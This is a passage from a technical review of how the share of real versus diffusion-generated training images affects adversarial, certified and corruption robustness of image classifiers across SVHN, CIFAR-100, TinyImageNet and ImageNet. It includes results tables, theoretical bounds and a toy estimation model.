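| SVHN | DDPM | 4.89 | 1 million | 0.4 | 60.90% | Published sweep |
| SVHN | EDM | 1.39 | 1 million | 0.2 | 61.85% | Reported setting |
| SVHN | EDM | 1.39 | 50 million | 0.2 | 64.01% | Reported setting |
| CIFAR-100 | None | – | – | 1 | 28.75% (AA+MT) | – |
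| CIFAR-100 | DDPM | 5.58 | 1 million | 0.3 (inferred) | 31.23% (AA+MT), 30.81% (AutoAttack) | Published sweep |
| CIFAR-100 | EDM | 2.09 | 1 million | 0.3 | 35.65% | Reported setting |
| CIFAR-100 | EDM | 2.09 | 50 million | 0.2 | 38.83% | Reported setting |
| TinyImageNet | None | – | – | 1 | 21.56% | – |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on TinyImageNet | Not given | 1 million | 0.4 | 23.40% | Reported setting |
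| TinyImageNet | DDPM trained on ImageNet | Not given | 1 million | 0.3 | 26.66% | Published sweep |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on ImageNet | Not given | 1 million | 0.2 | 31.30% | Reported setting |
| ImageNet | None | – | – | 1 | 44.44% | – |
| ImageNet | DDPM | Not given | 5 million | 0.8 | 45.30% | Reported setting |

Every row uses a WRN-28-10 classifier except the last two, which use a ResNet-152 and the smaller limit of 4/255. FIDs are comparable only within a dataset. The network that computes them was trained on photographs of objects, so its features may describe house numbers poorly.

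### SVHN: 0.4 with DDPM, 0.2 with EDM

SVHN has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images. With a million DDPM images at α = 0.4, robust accuracy rose by 4.07 points and clean accuracy rose from 92.87% to 94.15%. Rebuffi and colleagues report the same accuracies, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same classifier here too.

The best α was one step higher than the best α for DDPM images on CIFAR-10, which was 0.3. The difference could be chance, since neighbouring fractions often score almost the same and neither paper reports how much SVHN results vary between runs.

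If the difference is real, dataset size could explain it. SVHN has almost 50% more training images than CIFAR-10, so each real image appears less often at any given α. At α = 0.4, a real SVHN image has 9.1 times the weight of a generated one, close to the 8.6 for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation, because the ordinary classifier that labeled the DDPM images was right on 96.54% of SVHN images, slightly more than on CIFAR-10.

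Wang and colleagues trained an EDM model on the SVHN training set and halved α to 0.2. With a million images and the batch size and number of epochs they list for the DDPM run, robust accuracy rose by a further 0.95 points, to 61.85%. They changed the generator, the source of the labels and α together, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them. The gain is also small for such a large improvement in FID. On CIFAR-10, the same change of generator raised robust accuracy by more than 3 points, although FID fell by a smaller proportion.

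On SVHN, Wang and colleagues kept α at 0.2 even with 50 million generated images, whereas on the CIFAR datasets they lowered it for sets of more than a million. Each generated image appeared about 47 times in the SVHN run with one million images and about twice in the run with 50 million. If repetition made generated images much less useful, the smaller set should have needed more real data. The shared value of 0.2 suggests that this effect is weak, unless they didn't tune α separately for the two sets. The run with the larger set also used bigger batches and twice as many epochs, so set size doesn't explain all of the 2.16-point difference between the two runs.

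### CIFAR-100: a tenth as many real images per class

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, so each class has 500 real images instead of 5,000. A million generated images add 10,000 per class, which is still 20 for every real image. α = 0.3 still gives each real image 8.6 times the weight of a generated one.

Having few real images per class could raise or lower the best α. Five hundred images show only a little of the variety within a class, so generated images should be more useful and the best α should be lower. But the generator and the classifier that labels its output also have to learn each class from those 500 images. If the generated images or their labels are worse as a result, the best α should be higher.

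The generated images for CIFAR-100 had less accurate labels. Gowal and colleagues' labeler was right on 79.98% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 95.68% for CIFAR-10. Their DDPM for CIFAR-100 also had a higher FID, at 5.58. If the best α was still 0.3 on both datasets, the opposing effects either roughly cancelled out or were too small to show in a sweep with steps of about 0.1.

The DDPM images helped less than on CIFAR-10. At the best ratio in the sweep, robust accuracy was 2.48 points higher than with real images alone. This is a relative gain of 9%, compared with 12% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 59.05% to 59.18%.

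Rebuffi and colleagues found that a larger classifier, WRN-70-16, gained more on CIFAR-100, with robust accuracy rising 3.31 points, from 30.62% to 33.93%. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had gained almost equally. The CIFAR-100 result fits the theory that a larger classifier copes better with imperfect training images, which would also let it use a lower α. But the evidence is weak, because they swept α only for the smaller network and reported no repeated CIFAR-100 runs.

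Adding CutMix to the recipe with DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 1.62 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 on SVHN, but did not raise it on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 batches evidently still lacked some useful variety, even with a million generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues published no sweep of α with CutMix, so the best value might differ when training includes it.

With EDM images, Wang and colleagues applied the same rule for α to CIFAR-100 as to CIFAR-10. The table gives their results.

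| Classifier | Generated images | α | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 0.3 | 512 | 400 | 68.06% | 35.65% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 0.2 | 2,048 | 1,600 | 72.58% | 38.83% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 0.3 | 512 | 400 | 70.21% | 38.69% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 0.2 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% |

These results should be compared with the DDPM ones under the same attack. AutoAttack and AA+MT agree closely on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 AutoAttack gives scores 0.4 to 0.8 points lower for the classifiers that Rebuffi and colleagues tested with both. Under AutoAttack, replacing a million DDPM images with a million EDM images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 by 4.84 points, from 30.81% to 35.65%, and its clean accuracy by 8.88 points. The same replacement on CIFAR-10 gave much smaller gains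 of 2.62 points in robust accuracy and 5.15 points in clean accuracy.

Better labels probably account for part of this, since EDM images don't need labels from a classifier that is wrong a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues also filtered the one-million-image set as they had for CIFAR-10, which should have removed many images that didn't match their class.

If wrong labels raised the best α for DDPM images, the best α for EDM images could be below 0.3. A sweep of α on CIFAR-100 with EDM images would test this, and would be more informative than another sweep on CIFAR-10, where the pseudo-labels were already good.

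### TinyImageNet: two generators, two fractions

TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 500 for each of 200 classes taken from ImageNet's 1,000. Outside CIFAR-10, it offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison of generators.

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 twice, each time for 400 epochs with batches of 512 and a million images from a different EDM model. They trained one EDM model on TinyImageNet alone and used α = 0.4 with its images. The other was a published model trained on all of ImageNet. They generated only images of the 200 TinyImageNet classes with it and used α = 0.2.

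The classifier reached 23.40% robust and 53.62% clean accuracy with images from the TinyImageNet model, and 31.30% robust and 65.19% clean accuracy with images from the ImageNet model. This fits the idea that better generated images can replace more of the real ones. However, Wang and colleagues published only one run per generator, and showing that the best α differs between the generators would require training with both fractions for each.

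The change in α is very unlikely to explain much of the 7.90-point gap in robust accuracy, because scores in the 2020 sweep with web photographs varied by at most 0.32 points between α = 0.2 and 0.4. Almost all of the gap must come from the generated images themselves.

The ImageNet model that generated those images was also trained on far more real data. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, roughly 13 times as many as TinyImageNet, including many more photographs of TinyImageNet's 200 classes. The generated images can therefore contain information that TinyImageNet doesn't. In this respect they resemble the web photographs added to CIFAR-10 more than images from a generator trained only on the original training set. The lower α could reflect this extra information, better image quality or both.

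TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so a generator trained on ImageNet may also have learned from some of TinyImageNet's test images. That could inflate the 31.30% result.

The DDPM run on TinyImageNet helps to separate the effect of image quality from that of extra data, because its generator, like the EDM one, was trained on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues restricted theirs to the same 200 classes and reached 26.66% robust accuracy at the best point of their sweep. (One of their footnotes names StyleGAN2 as the generator, but the rest of the paper describes a class-conditional DDPM.) The EDM images gave 4.64 points more, in a run that Wang and colleagues list with half the epochs and half the batch size. The run with the better generator again used a lower α, 0.2 instead of 0.3, but the two values are adjacent on the usual grid and only the 0.3 comes from a published sweep.

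The number of real images per class doesn't determine how useful generated ones are. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet both have 500 per class, but images from an EDM model trained only on CIFAR-100 raised robust accuracy by about 7 points over training without generated images, while images from one trained only on TinyImageNet raised it by 1.84 points. Larger images are probably harder to generate well from so few examples. Wang and colleagues also filtered the generated images for CIFAR-100 but not for TinyImageNet.

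### ImageNet and the size of the original dataset

The highest α in the table is 0.8, which Gowal and colleagues used on ImageNet. They reported no sweep over α. The generated images raised robust accuracy by 2.27 points after 100 epochs of training, from 40.04% to 42.31%, but by only 0.86 points after 200 epochs.

An α of 0.8 is much higher than the values for smaller datasets, partly because ImageNet has more real images. With 1.28 million real images and five million generated ones, drawing at random from the whole pool would give an α of about 0.2, compared with 0.05 for CIFAR-10 with a million generated images. ImageNet would need an α of about 0.69 to give each real image the same weight relative to a generated one as CIFAR-10 does at α = 0.3. At α = 0.8, that relative weight is 15.6, nearly twice the CIFAR-10 value.

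A larger original dataset could need a higher α because its images repeat less often and offer more variety, so replacing them with generated ones helps less. SVHN and ImageNet both fit this explanation, but the quality of their generated images could also explain their higher fractions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the CIFAR-10 sweep with half of the real images and the same generated set. If the size of the original dataset matters, the best α should fall.

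## Certified robustness and corruption robustness: the same choice under other training goals

Researchers also use EDM images to train classifiers for certified robustness and corruption robustness, and again have to choose a real fraction (α). Certified training, which produces classifiers with provable robustness, works well with α values of 0.25 to 0.3, much like adversarial training. Training against ordinary image damage, such as noise and blur, works best with about half real images.

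### What a certificate proves

A stronger attack might still fool a classifier that withstands AutoAttack. A certificate rules this out. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a distance, computed from the classifier itself, within which no change to an image can alter the prediction.

Most certificates in the experiments below rely on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the image changes. The classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. If that score is far enough ahead, no small change can let another class overtake it. When distance means the Euclidean length of the change, the certified distance is

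(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

Designers usually build the network so that L is at most 1. A lead of 0.2 then certifies a Euclidean distance of about 0.14, or 36/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Many certified classifiers aim for this distance. The usual limit in adversarial training allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8/255, which gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about twelve times as large.

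Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier classifies correctly and can certify up to the chosen limit. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) presents a CIFAR-10 classifier with a lower bound of 78.1% and an upper bound of 82.3% at a limit of 36/255.

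### A curve that levels off at 0.3

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 with Wang's EDM images. They kept each epoch at 50,000 images and varied α for two networks. ℓ∞-dist Net certifies against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. LOT-S, a ten-layer convolutional network, certifies against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255.

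Clean accuracy levelled off when 60% of the images were generated (α = 0.4), and certified accuracy levelled off at 70% (α = 0.3). Both networks did better on both measures with only generated images than with only real images.

Altstidl and colleagues plotted the sweep but did not list its values. They report numerical results from their main experiments for the same networks trained with real images only and with a million generated images at α = 0.3.

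| Network | Epochs | Clean, α = 1 | Clean, α = 0.3 | Certified, α = 1 | Certified, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 800 | 57.34% | 61.04% | 34.25% | 36.98% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 57.19% | 62.02% | 34.00% | 37.53% |
| LOT-S | 200 | 76.60% | 79.19% | 63.45% | 65.81% |
| LOT-S | 600 | 76.75% | 80.36% | 63.81% | 67.75% |

In adversarial training, Wang and colleagues used a real share of 0.3 with a million EDM images and 0.2 with more, and accuracy fell again when they removed all the real images. Accuracy falls less in the certified sweep, as Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues point out in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, a later version of the same study. For these two networks, 0.3 is roughly the largest real share that gives the full benefit of the generated images, though smaller shares may do about as well.

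The exact point where each curve levels off is uncertain. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration once, because even that took about 5,000 GPU hours. They estimate that a different random seed or another small adjustment can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, which could easily be more than the difference between neighbouring fractions.

Wang's 0.3 probably did not depend on filtering, at least in certified training. Altstidl and colleagues also arrived at 0.3 in their sweep, even though they drew a random million from the same five million images, to avoid any bias from Wang's filter, and did not filter their larger sets either.

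### A second sweep, with a clear loss at zero

Hu and colleagues found a larger benefit from keeping some real images. They trained a bigger network, with L tightly controlled, on batches of 1,024. They generated their own EDM images and discarded the 20% that an ordinary classifier found least typical of their intended class. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Real : generated | α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
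|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 1 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1:2 | 0.33 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1:3 | 0.25 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| 0:1 | 0 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Going from 25% real images to none lowers certified accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. Both drops are well above the 0.5 to 1 point that Altstidl and colleagues attribute to small adjustments. The best fraction could be below 25%, because accuracy was still rising as the fraction of real images fell to 25%, and Hu and colleagues tested nothing between 25% and zero.

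The same α was best on both datasets, although CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many real images per class. If adversarial training behaves the same way, having fewer real images per class does not by itself change the best α much.

Generated images help certified training less on ImageNet, which has many more real images than CIFAR-10. BRONet, a network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), gained 7.7 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from four million generated images, but only 3.1 points on ImageNet from two million. This fits the idea that real images are harder to replace when the original dataset is large, though the generated images for the two datasets also came from different generators.

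### Why generated images help certified classifiers

Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify. Limiting L also limits what a network can represent, so certified networks have trouble fitting even their training data. They use much of their capacity on unusual real images and on images close to a decision boundary. Replacing some of these with easier images would free capacity for a more robust boundary. Training accuracy rises faster on generated images, which is indirect evidence for this explanation.

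Altstidl and colleagues instead suggest that generated images help by reducing overfitting. The networks that gained most from them tended to have the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. The clearest example is SortNet, another certified network. Its designers used dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% when SortNet trained only on real images, but raised it slightly, from 41.32% to 41.71%, when training included generated images.

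One explanation assumes that the network has too little capacity and the other that it overfits, so they may apply to different networks. Only Hu's explanation implies that the difficulty of the generated images should affect the best α, and neither group tested this.

### Repeating generated images up to 210 times

In adversarial training, a larger generated set may justify a lower α because its images repeat less often. Altstidl and colleagues kept α at 0.3 while varying the generated set from 50,000 to 10 million images, and found that certified accuracy hardly improved beyond one million.

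Repeating generated images made little difference for SortNet. It trained for 6,000 epochs with 35,000 generated images in each, so each image appeared about 210 times with a set of one million and about 21 times with a set of 10 million. Without dropout, certified accuracy was 41.76% with the smaller set and 41.78% with the larger one. There is therefore little reason to expect a lower best α with more than a million images for certified networks of this kind.

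Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the limit on L explains the plateau. In theory, the training loss of a network with this limit approaches its test loss as the dataset grows, and a million images may already be enough to bring the two close together. Adversarial training has no such built-in limit and seems to need more data.

Not every certified method benefits from generated images. MTL-IBP, which tracks how far a permitted change could shift the output of each layer, had 35.08% certified accuracy after 260 epochs with real images only. This fell to 32.04% with 100,000 generated images and to zero with five million, while clean accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.60%. (The published table swaps the labels for clean and certified accuracy.) Ordinary training would be expected to produce high clean accuracy and zero certified accuracy, so the robustness part of the training had evidently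 stopped working. Altstidl and colleagues did not report whether a larger real fraction would have prevented this.

### Corruption robustness: about half real

Corruption robustness is accuracy on images with corruptions such as noise, blur or fog. These corruptions aren't designed to fool a particular classifier, so researchers average accuracy over a fixed set of them instead of searching for the worst change. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C are corrupted versions of the usual test sets.

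In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained a WRN-28-4, a smaller version of WRN-28-10, on real images and a million of Wang's EDM images. They redrew some images of both kinds in the style of randomly chosen paintings. This keeps an image's shapes but replaces its textures, which are often unrealistic in generated images. They also used TrivialAugment, which applies a random simple change, such as a rotation or a colour shift.

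They first tested constant shares of generated images. With style transfer and TrivialAugment, the best α was about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about 0.4 on TinyImageNet. These values are higher than is usual in adversarial training, perhaps because the augmentations make each real image more useful. Siedel and colleagues found that strong augmentation generally reduced both the benefit of generated images and the best share of them. The table shows the benefit of generated images with and without the two techniques.

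| Dataset | Style transfer and TrivialAugment | Clean, real only | Clean, mixed | Corrupted, real only | Corrupted, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No | 77.43% | 80.26% | 48.84% | 51.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 82.09% | 82.40% | 70.10% | 71.56% |
| TinyImageNet | No | 61.95% | 73.37% | 24.61% | 33.74% |
| TinyImageNet | Yes | 68.10% | 73.07% | 44.41% | 48.00% |

The gains are larger on TinyImageNet partly because its generator had trained on all of ImageNet.

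The style transfer results also show that FID is a poor guide to the best α. Redrawing 40% of the generated CIFAR-100 images raised their FID from 3.32 to 9.55 but improved the classifier. Style transfer also seemed to allow a larger share of generated images than other augmentations did, even though a worse FID might suggest using more real ones.

The true best α could be somewhat above 0.5. Siedel and colleagues chose α using a fifth of the training images, which they had held back from the classifier. The diffusion model had already learned from those images, so its output resembles them more closely than new photographs. Siedel and colleagues warn that this makes the best share of generated images look larger than it is.

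An equal mix is also common in object detection, where Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, fixed α at 0.5 and expected better generators to justify less real data. (They recommend a mixing ratio closer to 0, which under their own definition would mean fewer generated images, but the context suggests the opposite.)

### Letting the share change during training

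Siedel and colleagues then let the share of generated images change during training. They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a classifier in parallel and adjusts their settings along the way. They trained 24 copies, starting with half real images. After each epoch, the search ranked the copies by the average of their clean and corrupted accuracy on the held-back images, replaced weak copies with strong ones, and slightly altered their settings. These settings were the share of generated images and the shares of real and generated images to redraw in a painting's style.

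In the most successful schedules, the share of generated images drifted down from 0.5 during training. Siedel and colleagues then trained a new model with the best schedule for each dataset and evaluated it on the test set. The table compares these results with the best of three runs for each constant setting.

| Dataset | Clean, constant | Clean, changing | Corrupted, constant | Corrupted, changing |
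|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.66% | 96.81% | 91.66% | 91.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.40% | 82.60% | 71.56% | 71.55% |
| TinyImageNet | 73.07% | 71.24% | 48.76% | 47.78% |

Siedel and colleagues conclude that changing the settings seemed to hurt robustness. In these figures, only TinyImageNet shows a clear loss, and its size is uncertain because the paper also gives 48.00% for the constant settings. The differences on the CIFAR datasets are small enough to be due to chance.

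Training with a constant share of real images can show how many help over a whole run, but not when. The drift towards real images suggests that they become more useful later in training. A classifier might first learn general features from varied generated images, then use real ones to correct for the remaining differences between generated and real data. The bias in the held-back images favours generated data, so it is unlikely to have caused this drift.

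However, the search method could have caused the drift. Ranking the copies after every epoch favors changes that help immediately, even if they do harm later. More real images might raise accuracy for an epoch or two without improving the final classifier, which would explain why the schedules did not do better when replayed. The search also changed the amount of style transfer, and the drift raised the average share of real images as well as shifting them later in training.

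A direct test would keep style transfer fixed and compare three schedules that all average α = 0.5: constant, rising from 0.3 to 0.7, and falling from 0.7 to 0.3. If real images matter more late in training, the rising schedule should do best. The same test in adversarial training, with an average α of 0.3, would show whether the usual constant share wastes real images early on.

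## Why some real images still help

A classifier trained only on DDPM images gains 2.30 points of robust accuracy when real images replace some of them, even though the generator was trained on those same real images. The most likely reason is that the generator fails to reproduce part of what the real images contain. The real images' correct labels probably explain only a small part of the gain. No published experiment isolates either effect, so these explanations rest on theory and on comparisons between runs that differ in several ways.

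### Realism against repetition

Gowal and colleagues see the best real fraction (α) as a compromise. They describe the mixture as a merged distribution with a single labeler, which gives training-set images their true labels and all other images the ordinary classifier's labels.

In this form, raising α makes more of the labels correct, brings the merged distribution closer to the true one, and improves its coverage of realistic images. But it also reduces complementarity, because more of each batch repeats images that the classifier has already seen. This explanation fits the high α for blurred Gaussian samples and the low α for DDPM images. However, it has no formula for weighing the benefits against this loss, so it can't predict a value for α.

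Wang and colleagues found that repeating real images hurt robustness when batches contained no generated ones. Their WRN-28-10 was most robust after 91 of 400 epochs. By the last epoch, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images, so it had largely memorised the training set. With 20 million EDM images and α = 0.2, the model was most robust at epoch 2,358 of 2,400, when each real image had appeared more than 470 times. At low α, adding a real image to a batch therefore probably does more harm by displacing a generated image than by repeating a real one.

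Transforming the real images adds little variety. In the nearest-neighbour comparisons by Gowal and colleagues, 60.30% of CutMix images were closest to a training image and 7.40% to a test image. For RandAugment, which randomly changes colour and shape, the shares were 61.23% and 8.85%. For DDPM images, both shares were about 29%.

Once a batch contains enough generated images, adding variety through transformations seems to help little. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues got 63.35% robust accuracy using ordinary cropping and flipping, and between 62.81% and 63.30% using five stronger augmentation methods. If the generated images already supply enough variety, real images must help in some other way.

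### Correct labels

Real images come with true labels, whereas the labeler for the DDPM images is right on 95.68% of test images. If it is equally accurate on generated images, the share of correct labels in a mixed batch is

α + (1 − α) · 0.9568

The share of correct labels in a batch is 95.68% at α = 0 and 96.98% at α = 0.3, so the real images reduce the share of wrong labels by only 1.3 percentage points.

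Gowal and colleagues found that using a labeler with 74.47% accuracy lowered WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 2.58 points, which allows a rough estimate of how much cleaner labels help. Assuming that 30% of each batch was real, the less accurate labeler mislabeled about an additional 15% of the batch. Each additional 1% of wrong labels therefore lowered robust accuracy by about 0.17 points. At that rate, the cleaner labels at α = 0.3 explain about 0.2 of the 2.30 points gained from real images.

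The estimate assumes harm grows in proportion to the number of wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues found hardly any harm from raising the share of wrong labels from 7% to 23%, so a few errors may do even less harm than estimated. But pseudo-labels could be less accurate on DDPM images than on test images. If 10% of them were wrong, the real images would correct the labels on 3% of the batch, which would explain about 0.5 points.

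With the worse labeler, WRN-70-16's robust accuracy fell by 3.75 points, from 63.58% to 59.83%, which was a larger drop than WRN-28-10's. A larger network may fit wrong labels more closely, although this is only one comparison.

Sehwag and colleagues used a more accurate labeler, which correctly labeled 99.0% of CIFAR-10 test images. Their best weight on the real images was 0.4, slightly higher than the 0.3 for Gowal's DDPM images. If real images helped mainly through their labels, a better labeler should have reduced the need for them. The two teams used different classifiers and training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

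In another test, Wang and colleagues compared a version of EDM that takes the class as an input with one that doesn't. A classifier with 96.15% test accuracy labeled the second version's images. For both versions, they kept only the 20% of images that the classifier scored highest.

| EDM version | Denoising steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With class input | 20 | 1.824 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
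| With class input | 10 | 2.477 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Without class input | 20 | 1.963 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

At 20 steps, the class input improved both the images and the labels, so the gain of 0.90 points could come from either. The ten-step images have a worse FID than the images made without a class input, yet they gave 0.36 points more robust accuracy. That is about twice the typical difference between two runs, so image quality as measured by FID is probably not the whole explanation.

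Selection should already have removed most of the mislabeled images, because an image that the classifier scores very highly seldom has a doubtful label. This makes better labels a less likely explanation. The class input may also change the variety of images within each class, which neither FID nor label accuracy measures well.

A more direct experiment would mislabel real images as often as generated ones are already mislabeled. If the real images still added about 2 points, more accurate labels could not be the main reason they help.

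### How far generated images lie from real ones

Sehwag and colleagues provide a mathematical argument for realism. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution P as

Rob(h, P) = average over (x, y) from P of the distance from x to the nearest image that h does not label y

Let P be the distribution of real images and Q that of generated ones, with each class equally common in both. They prove that

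| Rob(h, Q) − Rob(h, P) | ≤ W(P, Q)

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Within each class, we pair real images with generated ones so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. W is the mean of these average distances over the classes.

The proof uses these pairs. If a generated image lies 5 units from its nearest adversarial example and 1 unit from its real partner, the real image lies at most 6 units from that adversarial example. The same argument works with the real and generated images swapped, so the two averages can't differ by more than the average distance within the pairs.

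For a mixture with real share α, the limit becomes (1 − α) · W(P, Q). In training, α is the weight given to real images, which can be much larger than their share of the whole pool. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that including real data should make little difference because the real share is usually very small, but they are describing the pool, where 50,000 real images are about 0.5% of the total if there are ten million generated ones. In training, they gave real images a weight of 0.4, which lowers the limit by 40%.

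This limit falls all the way to zero at α = 1, so on its own it would favor training only on real images. The theorem treats the real share as coming from the full distribution P, whereas training repeats a fixed set of 50,000 images. Sehwag and colleagues account for this separately:

robustness on real images ≥ robustness on the training set − generalization penalty − distribution-shift penalty

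The generalization penalty is the loss from training on a finite sample. A large generated set can reduce it, while real images reduce the distribution-shift penalty. The theorem covers only the distribution-shift penalty, so it can't determine the best ratio of real to generated images.

The limit also describes the worst case. For any classifier, Sehwag and colleagues can construct a distribution that reaches it, but an actual generator may do much less harm. In a test with artificial data, where they could calculate the distance, the difference in robustness stayed below the limit. The distance is hard to estimate for photographs, and the ARC score gives only a lower bound on it, W ≥ 4 · ARC. DDPM's low ARC is therefore consistent with a small distance but doesn't prove it.

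### A theory with an optimum between the extremes

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, derive a best mixture for ordinary training. They minimise

(1 − λ) · (average loss on n real samples) + λ · (expected loss on the generator's distribution)

so λ corresponds to 1 − α. The second part assumes an unlimited supply of generated samples. It acts as a regularizer, which makes the trained model depend less on any single real sample.

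They first study kernel regression, which fits a smooth curve to noisy points. Here, the generator is a second curve, and training pulls the fitted curve towards it. Up to constant factors, the test error is at most

(D + σ²) / (n · q²) + q^(2 − 1/(4r)) · D

D measures how far the generator's curve is from the true one, σ² is the noise in the real labels, and r describes how smooth the curves are. The ratio q = λ / (1 − λ) is the weight of generated data relative to real data. As q rises, the first term falls because generated data makes the fit more stable, while the second term rises because the fit also copies the generator's errors. The sum is smallest at an intermediate q.

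The best q is roughly proportional to the fourth root of (D + σ²) / (n · D). The exponents printed for the error limit and the best ratio differ slightly, but both give roughly a fourth root. It therefore helps to use more generated data when the generator is better and less when the real dataset is larger. If n were 16 times as large, the best q would be about half as large. This supports the idea that ImageNet needs a higher α than CIFAR-10 partly because it has more real images.

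Shidani and colleagues then extend the analysis beyond kernel regression under several assumptions:

- The model's output changes at a limited rate as the input changes, and any two candidate models differ by a bounded amount.
- The loss is a smooth, strongly convex function of the model's prediction, so it curves upward by at least a minimum amount.
- The real and synthetic data have finite variance, and real data is not too thinly spread around any real sample.
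- The real dataset is large enough, and both the lowest achievable error and the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data are small enough.

The resulting limit again has a mismatch term, which grows with λ, and an instability term, which shrinks with more generated data. If the two distributions are identical, the best λ is 1, and real samples are no more useful than generated ones.

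This theory gives only limited support for the existence of a best mixture. Shidani and colleagues first tried the usual formulation with a finite generated set. Its error bound was lowest with either no generated data or an unlimited amount. They switched to the regularizer because that result didn't match experiments, so the intermediate optimum is not an independent prediction. The more general bound also leaves out constant factors, and it favors some real data only if the mismatch term outweighs the instability term.

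Adversarial training also violates the theory's assumption that the loss depends only on the prediction for the training image itself. An adversarial loss depends on predictions for all the permitted changes to that image. The theory therefore provides a plausible mechanism for adversarial training, but no guarantee and no value for α.

### A toy calculation

Estimating a single average is a simpler problem than training a classifier, so it only illustrates how the number of images and the generator's quality could affect the best α.

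Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of a population from n real samples and m generated ones. Both kinds have variance σ², but the generator's average is off by a bias b. The estimate gives weight α to the average of the real samples and 1 − α to the average of the generated ones. If the errors of the two averages are independent, the expected squared error is

α² · σ²/n + (1 − α)² · (b² + σ²/m)

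Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α\* = (b² + σ²/m) / (b² + σ²/m + σ²/n)

This example uses σ = 1 and n = 50,000, with b² chosen so that α\* is 0.30 with a million generated samples. This makes b about 0.0028, which is smaller than the real average's typical error of 0.0045. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Setting | Best α |
|---|---|
| 1 million generated samples | 0.30 |
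| 5 million generated samples | 0.28 |
| Unlimited generated samples | 0.27 |
| 1 million generated samples, b² halved | 0.19 |
| 1 million generated samples, no bias | 0.05 |
| 1 million generated samples, 25,000 real ones | 0.18 |
| 1 million generated samples, 73,257 real ones (as in SVHN) | 0.39 |

Without bias, the best α is the real share of the whole pool, so that all samples count equally. Bias is the only reason to give a real sample more weight than a generated one. The best relative weight of a real sample is 1 + m · b²/σ², which rises from 8.6 with a million generated samples to 39 with five million. So the relative weight can grow several-fold while α hardly changes.

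In this example, a better generator could lower the best α from 0.3 to 0.2, but more generated samples couldn't, because even an unlimited supply gives 0.27. This casts some doubt on whether set size explains the lower α that Wang and colleagues used with more than a million images. The example also fits the 2020 sweeps with web photographs, where doubling the set left the best α at 0.3.

The toy model is less accurate about the effect of generator quality. EDM's FID is about 45% lower than DDPM's. If b² fell by the same proportion, the best α would drop from 0.30 to about 0.21, but it stayed at 0.3 in the published sweeps. FID may not measure the kind of bias that matters here. The sweeps may also have been too noisy to detect the shift, since using 0.30 instead of 0.21 would raise the toy model's squared error by only about 5%.

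The curve is just as flat around the original optimum of 0.30. Moving to 0.2 or 0.4 raises the squared error by 5%, whereas using no real samples raises it by 43% and using no generated samples more than triples it. This may be why neighbouring fractions are hard to tell apart in real experiments, even when both extremes are clearly worse.

The value for SVHN is close to the 0.4 used with DDPM images on that dataset. This may be a coincidence, since there is no evidence that the DDPM models for SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same bias.

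### When the generator learned from the same images

The toy model assumes that the errors of the real and generated averages are independent. That is reasonable for web photographs but not for DDPM or EDM images. If the CIFAR-10 training set happens to contain too many brown horses, the generator will probably make too many as well.

To include this, let R be the expected squared error of the real average and G that of the generated average. Let C be the expected product of the two errors, which is zero if they are independent. The best weight becomes

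α\* = (G − C) / (R + G − 2C)

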